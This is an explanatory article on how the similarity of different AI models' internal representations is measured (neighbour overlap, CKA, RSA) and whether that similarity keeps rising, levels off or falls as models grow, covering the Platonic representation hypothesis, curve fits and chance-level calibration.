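# Whether the similarity between AI models' representations keeps rising, levels off or falls as models grow more capable

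## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers on the way to its output. Networks that different groups have built with different data and designs often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Among the models researchers have compared so far, the more capable ones tend to resemble one another more. It isn't known whether, beyond the tested range, this resemblance will grow until the networks' internal descriptions are identical, level off before then, or shrink.

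Researchers hope to use a trend among weaker models to infer how models that are much stronger will represent the world. If similarity keeps rising, what they learn about how today's models represent animals or colours should roughly carry over to future models. If it levels off or falls, that inference will fail at some point, possibly without warning. But "more similar" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a way to measure similarity, because the same two networks can look close on one measure and far apart on another.

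### Representations

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a network produces for an input. Networks are made of layers of simple units, and each unit produces one number, so a layer with 4,096 units represents each input as a list of 4,096 numbers. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the representations of a set of inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit.

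Two such matrices can't be usefully compared entry by entry, because the order of the units is arbitrary and the networks may have different numbers of them. Rotating all the vectors together also changes the entries, but leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. Neuroscientists had already faced this problem when comparing brain recordings with computer models, since nobody knows which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed describing each system by a table of how differently it responds to each pair of inputs, and then comparing the tables.

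In machine learning the usual table is a matrix of inner products,

$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

where f(x_i) is the network's vector for input i. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so for vectors of equal length it is largest when they point the same way. A similarity score is a number for how alike two such tables are. Its maximum is usually 1. Two representations that reach the maximum are identical in everything the score measures, which may be a good deal less than everything.

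Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations, so similar behaviour, such as getting the same exam questions right, is not enough to show that their representations are similar.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The score at the centre of the recent debate is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take a set of n inputs, called the gallery, and run all of them through both networks. For each input, list the k other inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in network A, and do the same in network B. Count how many names the two lists share, divide by k, and average over all the inputs:

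$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in network A.

A small invented case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that each network has only one unit, so that it places every input at a point on a line, and that the gallery holds six pictures. Network A puts the horse near the other animals. Network B puts it next to the cart. With k = 2:

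| Picture | Place in A | Place in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| horse | 3 | 9 | dog, cat | cart, car | 0 of 2 |
| cart | 7 | 10 | car, lorry | horse, car | 1 of 2 |
| car | 9 | 13 | lorry, cart | cart, horse | 1 of 2 |
| lorry | 10 | 20 | car, cart | car, cart | 2 of 2 |

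The shares are 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They add up to 4, and 4 divided by 6 gives an overlap of 0.67.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because two networks can share neighbours by chance. If network B chose its two neighbours at random from the five other pictures, each of A's neighbours would be among them with probability 2/5, so the expected overlap would be 0.4. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which rises with k. At k = 5, any two networks would score a perfect 1 on the six pictures, because both lists would contain all five other pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score also climbs to 1 in real data as k approaches the size of the gallery. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the values that matter most below, chance is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

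Overlap ignores the order of the neighbours within a list and their distances. Moving the lorry from 20 to 2,000 in network B would not change the score, since the lorry's nearest neighbours would still be the car and the cart, and the lorry would still not be on any other item's list.

### CKA and RSA

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes the numbers themselves into account. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a tool for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the two matrices of activations, with one row per input, after subtracting from each column its own average. Linear CKA is then

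$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where the bars with the subscript F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large when pairs of inputs that have a high inner product in one network also have a high one in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. For networks with a single unit the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which for the six pictures is 0.88.

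Rotating or reflecting a representation, reordering its units or multiplying all of it by one constant does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that any score unaffected by such stretching gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide networks. As a sanity check, they also trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights and looked, for each layer of one, for the most similar layer of another. This should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA identified it 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for an older score based on canonical correlations, which is unaffected by stretching.

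A drawback of CKA is that it weights each direction by how much of the inputs' variation it carries. Two networks that share a few high-variation directions can therefore score close to 1 even if they differ in many low-variation ones, which may well carry fine distinctions.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is the method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues devised for brains. In the form that Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, use for language models, the dissimilarity of two inputs is one minus the correlation between their vectors. One lists these dissimilarities for every pair of inputs, in the same order for both networks, and computes

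$$\text{RSA}(A,B) = \rho\,(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij}) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j,$$

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values, RSA stays the same when every distance grows by any rule that preserves their order. Six pictures make fifteen pairs, and with plain distance along the line (a single unit allows no correlation between vectors) their RSA score is 0.81.

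The same pair of toy networks scores 0.67, 0.81 or 0.88, depending on the formula. Moving the lorry in network B out to 2,000 leaves the overlap at 0.67 but lowers RSA to 0.58 and CKA to 0.34. All three calculations are correct. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) explains that overlap compares which inputs belong together, while CKA and RSA compare numerical relations among them.

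RSA counts every pair of inputs equally, and nearly all pairs are far apart. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, of which at most 10,000, or two per cent, join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. A high RSA score therefore mostly reflects similarity in broad layout. Wu and Khosla compared sixteen language models on ordinary web text, first over all pairs and then over only the closest ones. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs, but about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods, which contained half a per cent of the inputs. The models' representations fairly consistently place sport far from cookery, but they often differ on which of two sentences about cookery is closer to a third.

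### The trend that Huh and colleagues reported

The idea that similarity rises with capability predates 2024, but the present debate starts with a paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues that year. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reported two measurements, both using nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 10.

The first compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 collection as the gallery. It ranked the models by capability on 19 image-classification tasks from a standard test of how well a model's representations transfer to new problems. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best result in the pool. The models were then grouped by how many tasks they solved, and the overlap was averaged within each group. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few differed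 both from one another and from the strong models.

Of the 78 models, 17 are vision transformers, a more modern design, and 61 are ResNets, an older kind of image network. Forty-nine of the ResNets are small and differ mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Much of the variation in capability in this experiment must therefore come from training data, so the result does not show how similarity changes with size alone.

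The second measurement compared vision models with language models. A language model cannot process images and these vision models cannot process text, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. Each image's nearest neighbours were found among the other images, and each caption's among the other captions. The overlap is the share of neighbours that an image and its caption have in common. For example, if pictures of a pier and a harbour are among the ten nearest to a picture of a lighthouse, the score goes up when the captions for the pier and the harbour are also among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption.

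Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's activations over all the words in each caption. They did not know in advance which layers of two such different networks would match best, so they computed the overlap for every pair of layers, one from each network, and kept the highest value. The highest of many values is bound to be larger than one picked at random, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that models' width and depth can inflate similarity scores in general.

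*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures a language model's capability by how well it predicts text. The score is one minus the bits per byte (the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of a large sample of web pages). Across the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, the overlap with vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Larger and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. The CLIP models scored highest, but they were trained on images paired with captions, so their match with language is partly built in. The match weakened after CLIP was trained further on plain image classification.

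The overlap clearly rises but remains low, with a highest value of 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. At that level, an image and its caption share on average between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, about 16 times as many as unrelated representations would. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise around a strong match or consists of major differences that still need explaining. If the gap is noise, 0.16 may already be near the maximum that two such models can reach, which would leave little further rise to extrapolate. If it consists of real differences, the overlap could rise much further, but the data do not show whether it will as models improve.

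They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They preferred comparing neighbours because CKA requires models to agree about all pairs of items, and it may not matter much whether two models agree on exactly how far an orange is from Bill Gates. This argument is reasonable, but the best-known version of the trend was still found with a single score, chosen after another had failed to show it clearly.

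From these results and a survey of earlier work, Huh and colleagues drew a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their training objective and whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the events in the world that produce them correspond to the reality. According to the hypothesis, a network that models its own kind of data well enough ends up representing the statistics of those events, and because the events are the same for all networks, their representations end up the same too. Huh and colleagues proposed three causes: fewer representations suit a model that has to perform many tasks, a larger model is more likely to reach the best representation,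 and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, more strongly the larger they are.

This claim has three parts: similarity rises with capability, the rise has a single endpoint, and that endpoint is a model of reality. The two measurements address the first part, which one could accept while doubting the others. Huh and colleagues call the second part the "Anna Karenina scenario", a name they take from earlier work. In this scenario, all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues concede that networks might instead grow alike because their builders copy one another's designs and use the same hardware. That similarity would last only as long as those practices continued. They also accept that two models cannot reach the same representation if their inputs carry different information.

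### Three kinds of comparison

"Similarity between models" covers three different comparisons, and a trend in one of them is poor evidence for a trend in another.

In a same-modality pair, both models take the same kind of data, as do the 78 vision models and the sixteen language models of Wu and Khosla. Both networks receive exactly the same inputs, so the inputs don't prevent a score of 1, and under favourable conditions scores come close to it. Kornblith and colleagues trained small image classifiers of one design on one dataset, varying only their width and random starting weights. As the networks became wider, the CKA between them approached 1, first in the early layers. This is the closest result in this literature to full convergence, but the networks shared a design, a dataset and a task, which is far from the situation of two companies' models. CKA also gives little weight to directions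 along which the representations vary little.

In a cross-modal pair, the two models take different kinds of data, such as Wikipedia images and their captions. The similarity score therefore depends on how well the images and captions match, as well as on the models. If the caption of a stone bridge photo gives only the name of a village, a language model cannot tell from it that the photo resembles other photos of stone bridges. Cross-modal scores are expected to be low for this reason, so a score of 0.16 cannot be compared directly with a same-modality score.

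The third comparison is between a model and a human. Researchers measure the human side either by asking people which things are more alike or by recording brain activity. The link with capability is much less regular here than in the other two comparisons. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared vision models with three collections of human similarity judgements and found that the training data and objective made a large difference, while the model's size and design made essentially none. For language models, *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that even small models' representations match human judgements about words very well, and size again did not appear to be the main factor. However, when the models had to state their judgements as output, larger ones came closer to people.

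López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies comparing language models with brain scans and concluded that the match tends to improve with model size and performance. In one of those studies, however, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed once researchers controlled for larger models' longer vectors. In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain's responses and scored how well it predicted them. Such a map can stretch some directions and discard others, so it can predict well even when the distances between inputs are quite different in the model and the brain. The resulting "brain score" is therefore not interchangeable with CKA, RSA or neighbour overlap.

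The human comparison also differs from the other two because the human side stays fixed, whereas both sides change when two models are compared across generations. This matters for any forecast because two families of models could become more similar to each other while both become less similar to people, and a rising curve of similarity between models would not show it.

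## Which curves fit the similarity data

Forecasting how similar stronger models' representations will be requires extending a curve beyond the models already measured. Huh and colleagues fitted straight lines to their data points. Other curves fit such points about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Saturation, plateau, ceiling and reversal

Let s(x) be the similarity score of models at capability x. Similarity saturates where the slope s′(x) is positive but shrinking, so each further step in capability raises the score by less. A plateau is a range of capability where the slope is indistinguishable from zero, given the scatter in the data. A ceiling is a value that the score cannot exceed under stated conditions, whether or not it reaches that value. A reversal is a fall in similarity as capability rises further, where the slope is negative.

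These four terms support different forecasts, though people tend to use them interchangeably. A score can saturate throughout its rise and still end at 1. A plateau may be temporary, because the rise can resume once developers train on a new kind of data. A score can approach a ceiling so slowly that no plateau is visible. Only a ceiling below 1 or a permanent reversal would rule out identical representations.

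### The candidate curves

Similarity scores cannot exceed 1, so a rising straight line must stop fitting at some level of compute. It is not yet known where that happens or which curve should replace the line. The usual candidates are below, where C is training compute and x = log₁₀ C, so an increase of 1 in x means ten times as much compute.

| Curve | Formula | What happens as compute keeps growing |
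|---|---|---|
| Line | s = p + qx | passes 1, which is impossible |
| Saturating power law | s = S − aC^(−b) | approaches the ceiling S |
| Logistic | s = S / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))) | approaches S after a slow start |
| Piecewise | one line up to a breakpoint, another after it | depends on the last slope |
| Hump | s = p + qx − rx² | peaks at x = q/2r, then falls |

In the power law, the gap between the score and its ceiling shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in compute. With b = 0.3, the gap halves each time. The logistic curve rises slowly at first, is steepest at half its ceiling and then slows down again. A piecewise curve, or its smooth version, the broken power law, can fit almost any past data, but we can't tell from a past break where the next one will come. The hump in the table is the simplest curve that rises and then falls. It eventually drops below zero, so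 it can only describe a limited range.

### Five curves through two points

Different curves can fit the same short range of data, as an invented example shows. Suppose models at some starting level of compute score 0.08 and models with a hundred times as much score 0.16. A line, three power laws with different ceilings and the parabola 0.08 + 0.05x − 0.005x², where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute, all pass through both points. The table gives their values between and beyond the points.

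| Curve | x = 1 | x = 4 | x = 6 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.120 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Power law, S = 1 | 0.121 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Power law, S = 0.4 | 0.123 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Power law, S = 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Parabola | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

At x = 1, in the middle of the data, the five curves lie within 0.011 of one another, but at x = 10 they range from 0.08 to 0.48. The lowest power law and the parabola still agree at x = 6, although the parabola has already passed its peak, so even a clear plateau would not show whether similarity had started to fall. Similarity could also rise higher than the line. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 through the same two points reaches 0.48 at x = 6 and 0.81 at x = 10. The line must eventually fail, but knowing this is of little practical use here because the line does not reach 1 until x = 23.

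Real scores vary by more than 0.011. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared image and video models with language models on 1,024 captioned videos. The highest overlap for an image model was 0.18 with language models outside Google's Gemma family and about 0.21 with a Gemma 2 model. That difference is more than twice the spread of the five curves at x = 1. Model size doesn't explain it, since the Gemma model had 9 billion parameters and the others included one with 70 billion.

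The ceiling S is hard to estimate because early data mostly determine two quantities, the starting level and the slope. For small b, the power law is approximately

$$s \approx (S - a) + (ab\ln 10)\,x .$$

Raising S and a together and lowering b to compensate gives nearly the same line. In the example, the line is similar for a ceiling of S = 1 with a = 0.92 and b = 0.02, and for a ceiling of S = 0.2 with a = 0.12 and b = 0.24. The two differ only in curvature. If models with equal compute typically differ by 0.02, it takes about 21 independent models at each of x = 0, 1 and 2 to tell the curve with S = 0.2 from a straight line at two standard errors. It takes about 290 at each level for S = 0.4, and about 2,900 for S = 1. A trend that still looks straight can therefore rule out a ceiling just above the data, but it cannot distinguish between higher ceilings.

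### Published fits

The clearest published bend comes from comparisons between models and brains. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, took more than 600 vision models that differed in training images, parameters and compute. They measured how well a linear map from each model's activations predicted eight sets of recordings, some from electrodes in macaques and some from human brain scans. To the scores they fitted

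$$s(X) = S - a\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-b},$$

where X is one of the three resources. The offset 10^λ flattens the left end of the curve, which suits designs that improve little until they have seen enough data. Similarity rose and then levelled off in all eight sets of recordings. It levelled off first along the parameter axis, while more training images went on helping for longer.

The fitting procedure comes from *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024). It minimises a loss that limits the influence of outliers, starts the search from a grid of initial values, and repeats the fit on 1,000 resamplings of the data to obtain 95 per cent intervals. In 2026, Gokce and colleagues also tested the curves on twelve models that they had left out of the fit. The largest used about 5,000 times as much compute as any model in the fit, by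 the researchers' own measure. The twelve still followed the predicted curves, and few extrapolations in this literature have been confirmed so far beyond the fitted data.

The fitted ceiling depends on which resource varies. In the 2024 study it was 0.44 when only model size grew, but 0.46 or 0.48, depending on the image collection, when the number of training images grew. A formula with two resources shows how this can happen:

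$$s(N, D) = S - \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} - \frac{c}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. If D stays fixed, its term never shrinks, and the curve in N levels off at S − c/D^β, below the true ceiling. Growing one resource alone can thus produce a plateau that disappears when the other grows too. The same could happen when researchers compare ever better language models with a single fixed vision model.

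Gokce and colleagues conclude that the training signal at least partly sets the level of the 2026 plateau. That level is not a limit of the networks' design, because they raised one model's average score from 0.529 to 0.535 by training it further on brain recordings. The gain is small, but ordinary training on images had almost stopped producing any.

The same method gives misleading ceilings when scores have not yet started to level off. In a separate analysis, Gokce and colleagues varied the number of recorded responses used to fit the linear map. In four of six datasets, the score was still rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, and the fitted ceiling was 1.0. In one of the four, a set of EEG recordings, the linear map scored only 0.245 with all the data. In such a case, a fitted ceiling of 1.0 means that the data show no sign of a limit, which is much weaker than evidence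 that the score will approach 1.

In 2024, Gokce and Schrimpf compared the errors that models and primates make in recognising objects. They fitted the curve 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06) to this behavioural similarity, where C is compute in units of 10¹³ operations. They predict near-perfect similarity at large scale, but by their formula the score reaches 0.9 only at around 10³² operations, far more than any model in the study used.

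For two artificial models, no one appears to have published a fitted asymptote with capability on the horizontal axis. The nearest thing is a fit by Zhu and colleagues, who kept the models fixed and varied how much they showed them. Their videos came with ten captions each, so they could give the vision model more frames and the language model more captions. The nearest-neighbour overlap followed

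$$s = S_\infty - \left(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\right),$$

with n_f frames and n_c captions. For the video model VideoMAEv2 paired with Gemma 2, the ceiling S∞ was about 0.41. For the image model DINOv2 it was about 0.37. These ceilings are more credible than one from a barely curved trend, since the data cover most of the bend along the caption axis. By the tenth caption, the caption term has shrunk to about a twentieth of its initial size.

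These ceilings are specific to each pair of models, however, and change when the models do. Across three sizes of DINOv2, S∞ rose from 0.287 to 0.339 to 0.365. The second gain is half the first, which could suggest that S∞ itself will level off not far above 0.365. On another video collection, the values were 0.311, 0.329 and 0.343, with hardly any slowing. Three sizes are too few to show whether S∞ levels off as models grow.

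As in the invented example, one of Zhu and colleagues' other fits matches the data closely but gives a ceiling that may not be meaningful. On the second collection, the smallest VideoMAEv2 had a fitted ceiling of 0.41, while its two larger versions had ceilings of about 0.30. The small model's frame exponent was only 0.075, so 72 per cent of the frame penalty remains even at 80 frames. With 80 frames and ten captions, the formula predicts a score of about 0.23. The ceiling lies far outside the data, even though the fit accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation in the scores.

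Zhu and colleagues also derive their formula. They treat the two models' vectors as noisy estimates of one ideal representation and show that the errors add up and shrink as a power of the sample size. The derivation makes the formula plausible, but it is not evidence for a shared ideal representation because it assumes one.

### How the axes change the shape

Whether a trend bends depends partly on what lies along the horizontal axis. The straight line of Huh and colleagues has one minus bits per byte on that axis. Studies of language-model training usually describe the prediction loss L as falling towards a floor E, because no model can foresee every next word. If similarity is linear in loss, then

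$$s = p - qL, \qquad L = E + AC^{-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = (p - qE) - qA\,C^{-b}.$$

The last expression is the saturating power law, with a ceiling at p − qE. The same trend is therefore a straight line when plotted against loss and a curve that levels off when plotted against compute. Similarity would have this ceiling even if it stayed linear in loss.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the overlap is 0.16 at a loss of 0.8 bits per byte and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 bit that the loss falls. If the loss cannot fall below 0.5 bits per byte, the overlap cannot exceed 0.28. A plot of overlap against compute would then level off near 0.28, and an observer might attribute this to the models' representations when it comes from the limited predictability of text.

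The argument depends on the relationship staying linear near the floor, which nobody has checked. The last reductions in loss might come from fine distinctions that change neighbour lists more than earlier progress did, which would steepen the line. Each vision model also has its own line, and better vision models have higher ones, so improving both the language and vision models could raise the ceiling even though text loss can't fall below its floor. E is also the asymptote of a fitted curve, so it is hard to estimate for the same reason as S.

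Benchmarks also distort the capability axis. As models approach a test's maximum score, large differences in ability produce only small differences in score. If similarity is still rising there, the curve becomes steep, and if it has levelled off, the plateau is too narrow to see. A test that is too hard for most models bunches the weaker ones near zero. Huh and colleagues plotted overlap against scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, and got a straight line. When they used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the same overlaps gave a sharply bent curve, because accuracy stayed low over a range of similarity scores and then rose steeply. Koepke and colleagues also found that the result depends on the test. Newer models partly continue the 2024 trend on HellaSwag but not on reasoning tests. The researchers note that recent models score close to the maximum on tests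 such as HellaSwag, and they rely more on harder tests.

The choice of vertical scale can also change which way a curve bends, but not whether it rises or falls. If we plot g(s) instead of s, where g is any increasing function, then by the chain rule the new slope is g′(s)s′, which has the same sign as the old one. The new curvature is g″(s)(s′)² + g′(s)s″, which may have the opposite sign. For instance, the straight line in the example runs through 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 at x = 0, 2 and 4. It doubles over the first interval and grows by only half over the second, so on a logarithmic scale it appears to level off. Huh and colleagues used a logarithmic scale when they mapped their 78 vision models, defining the distance between two models as minus the logarithm of their overlap.

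Whether similarity saturates thus depends partly on the choice of units. No increasing change of scale can turn a fall into a rise or move a ceiling from below identity to identity, so claims that similarity falls or has such a ceiling are more robust than the claim that its trend is slowing.

This protection fails when the change of scale differs from model to model. The calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues sets everything below a chance threshold to zero and rescales the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. Each pair of models has its own threshold, so calibration can change a trend's overall slope as well as its curvature. Fitting a map before comparing two sets of vectors changes the measure even more. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) compared images from two sky surveys and found that similarity depended more strongly on model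 size after they fitted a linear map than when they compared neighbours directly.

### Shared models and pooled families

The count of 21 models per level in the worked example is valid only if the observations are independent, and similarity scores rarely are. Seventy-eight models form 3,003 pairs, but each model appears in 77 of them, so one unusual model lowers 77 scores. If all the variation came from differences between individual models, an error bar that treated the pairs as independent would be too short by a factor of √77, or nearly nine. A safer method is to resample whole models, with all their pairs, and see how much the curve moves.

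Comparing many models with a single reference creates a related problem. Koepke and colleagues measured 55 language models against the vision model DINOv2, so all 55 scores reflect whatever is peculiar to DINOv2. Adding more language models would not make the resulting curve apply to vision and language models in general. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with other sizes of DINOv2 and left scaling the vision and language models together to future work.

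Pooling families of models can create a trend that exists in none of them. Suppose that an old family has a similarity score of 0.08 at every size, a newer one 0.12 and the newest 0.16, because each generation trained on better data. If the newer families also contain the larger models, the pooled scores rise with size. A forecast that extended this trend to larger models would mistake the effect of better data for the effect of scale. Pooling can also hide a trend. If the newest family starts from a lower level, the pooled scores may look flat even though similarity rises with size within every family.

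Average similarity can also change because the mix of model pairs changes. Koepke and colleagues report an RSA of about 0.95 for vision models from the same family and about 0.82 for a pair from different families. If same-family pairs made up a fifth of the pairs among weak models and three fifths among strong models, the average would rise from about 0.85 to 0.90 even if capability had no effect on any pair's similarity.

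Fitting a separate slope to each family avoids both errors, but it requires several models per family that differ only in scale. Gokce and Schrimpf trained such models themselves. Their families differed widely when training data were scarce, and the differences shrank as the data grew, so a single pooled curve would have mixed the effect of design with that of scale. Outside researchers cannot run this kind of experiment on the largest language models, because each developer releases only a few sizes and changes its data and methods from one generation to the next.

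## How the choice of measure changes the trend

Whether similarity appears to rise with capability depends on the score used to measure it. On the same models and the same 1,024 captioned images, one score can rise steadily while another stays flat. This is partly because some scores increase as models get bigger, even if the models' representations are unrelated.

### How model size inflates the scores

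More capable models usually have more units per layer and more layers. Gröger and colleagues showed that each of these can raise a similarity score by itself.

Width matters most for CKA, which compares two networks' tables of inner products between the vectors they assign to the same inputs. The diagonal of each table holds each vector's inner product with itself, which is large in any network. In a wide network, the vectors of unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles, so the other entries are small by comparison. When both networks are wide, the large diagonal their tables share raises the CKA score.

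Take n inputs and two unrelated representations with d_x and d_y independent units of variance 1. If C is the table of sample covariances between the units of one and the units of the other, Gröger and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

although every true covariance is zero. After CKA's normalisation, this leaves a chance level that grows in proportion to d/n while d is well below n. For Gaussian noise and two representations of equal width d, it works out at roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096.

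Units in real networks are correlated, so the effective width is smaller and the chance level lower. But the chance level still rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88) when Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths on a fixed set of 1,024 images.

Representations that really are similar also get inflated scores. If their CKA would be c with unlimited inputs, the same calculation gives about (d + cn)/(d + n) with n inputs and width d. For c = 0.2, the measured score is 0.36 at a width of 256 and 0.84 at 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting CKA tends to 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. This inflation may have contributed to the near-perfect CKA that Kornblith and colleagues found between wide image classifiers, depending on how many images they used relative to the width.

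Depth inflates scores because researchers report only the score of the best-matching pair of layers. With L_A layers in one model and L_B in the other, that is the highest of M = L_A L_B scores. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant C. The bound grows slowly. Going from 12 × 32 layers to 40 × 80 raises M from 384 to 3,200 but the square root only from 2.4 to 2.8. The real inflation is likely to be smaller still, because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

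Neighbour overlap is hardly inflated by model width or by choosing the best of many layer pairs. Its chance level, just under 0.01 in the 2024 experiment, is the same at any width. If we treat the items as independent, chance scores have a spread of about 0.001, so the best of 384 unrelated layer pairs would typically score about 0.013. Chance therefore explains very little of the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues observed. Width doesn't inflate RSA in this way either, because RSA leaves out each input's comparison with itself.

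### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance produces for each pair of models:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Using the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the layer pairs and keep the highest score again.
3. Repeat step 2 K times. They used 200 to 500 shuffles.
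4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take as the threshold τ the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. The significance level α is usually 0.05.
5. Rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

With 19 shuffles and α = 0.05, for instance, τ is the second highest of 20 scores, counting the correct pairing's. If the correct pairing scores highest, τ is the highest shuffled score.

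The two widths from the Gaussian example show what the rescaling does. For simplicity, we set τ equal to the chance level, although in practice τ is slightly higher.

| | Narrow pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 4,096 |
| Raw CKA | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Threshold τ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Raw CKA minus τ | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Calibrated CKA | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The raw score more than doubles even though the true similarity is 0.2 in both cases. Subtracting the threshold without dividing by 1 − τ would make similarity appear to fall instead. But wide models' calibrated scores are more sensitive to errors in the threshold. If both thresholds were 0.02 too high, the narrow pair's calibrated score would drop to 0.18 and the wide pair's to 0.11. Such errors could hide a real rise in similarity.

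The shuffling has to include the search for the best layers. Gröger and colleagues ran simulations with up to 128 unrelated layers per model, and when they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest result, the similarity scores were inflated again.

### Which trends survive

Gröger and colleagues then revisited Huh and colleagues' experiment, using the 204 pairs formed by 12 language models and 17 vision transformers. The width of the representations ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number, so CKA scores could be greatly inflated. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

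| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so the Procrustes results come from only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 models.

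The result for neighbour overlap is clear, but the result for CKA is less so. CKA's correlation with capability is 0.45, but only twelve language models supply the capability values, and with twelve independent observations a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level. The version of CKA without the diagonal shows no trend. The data are therefore compatible with either no rise in CKA or a modest one. Calibration removed most of the rise with capability, but it doesn't show that vision and language models lack a common overall layout, because all 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA.

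From these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, or "who is near whom". They add that the networks do not converge on how near those neighbours are.

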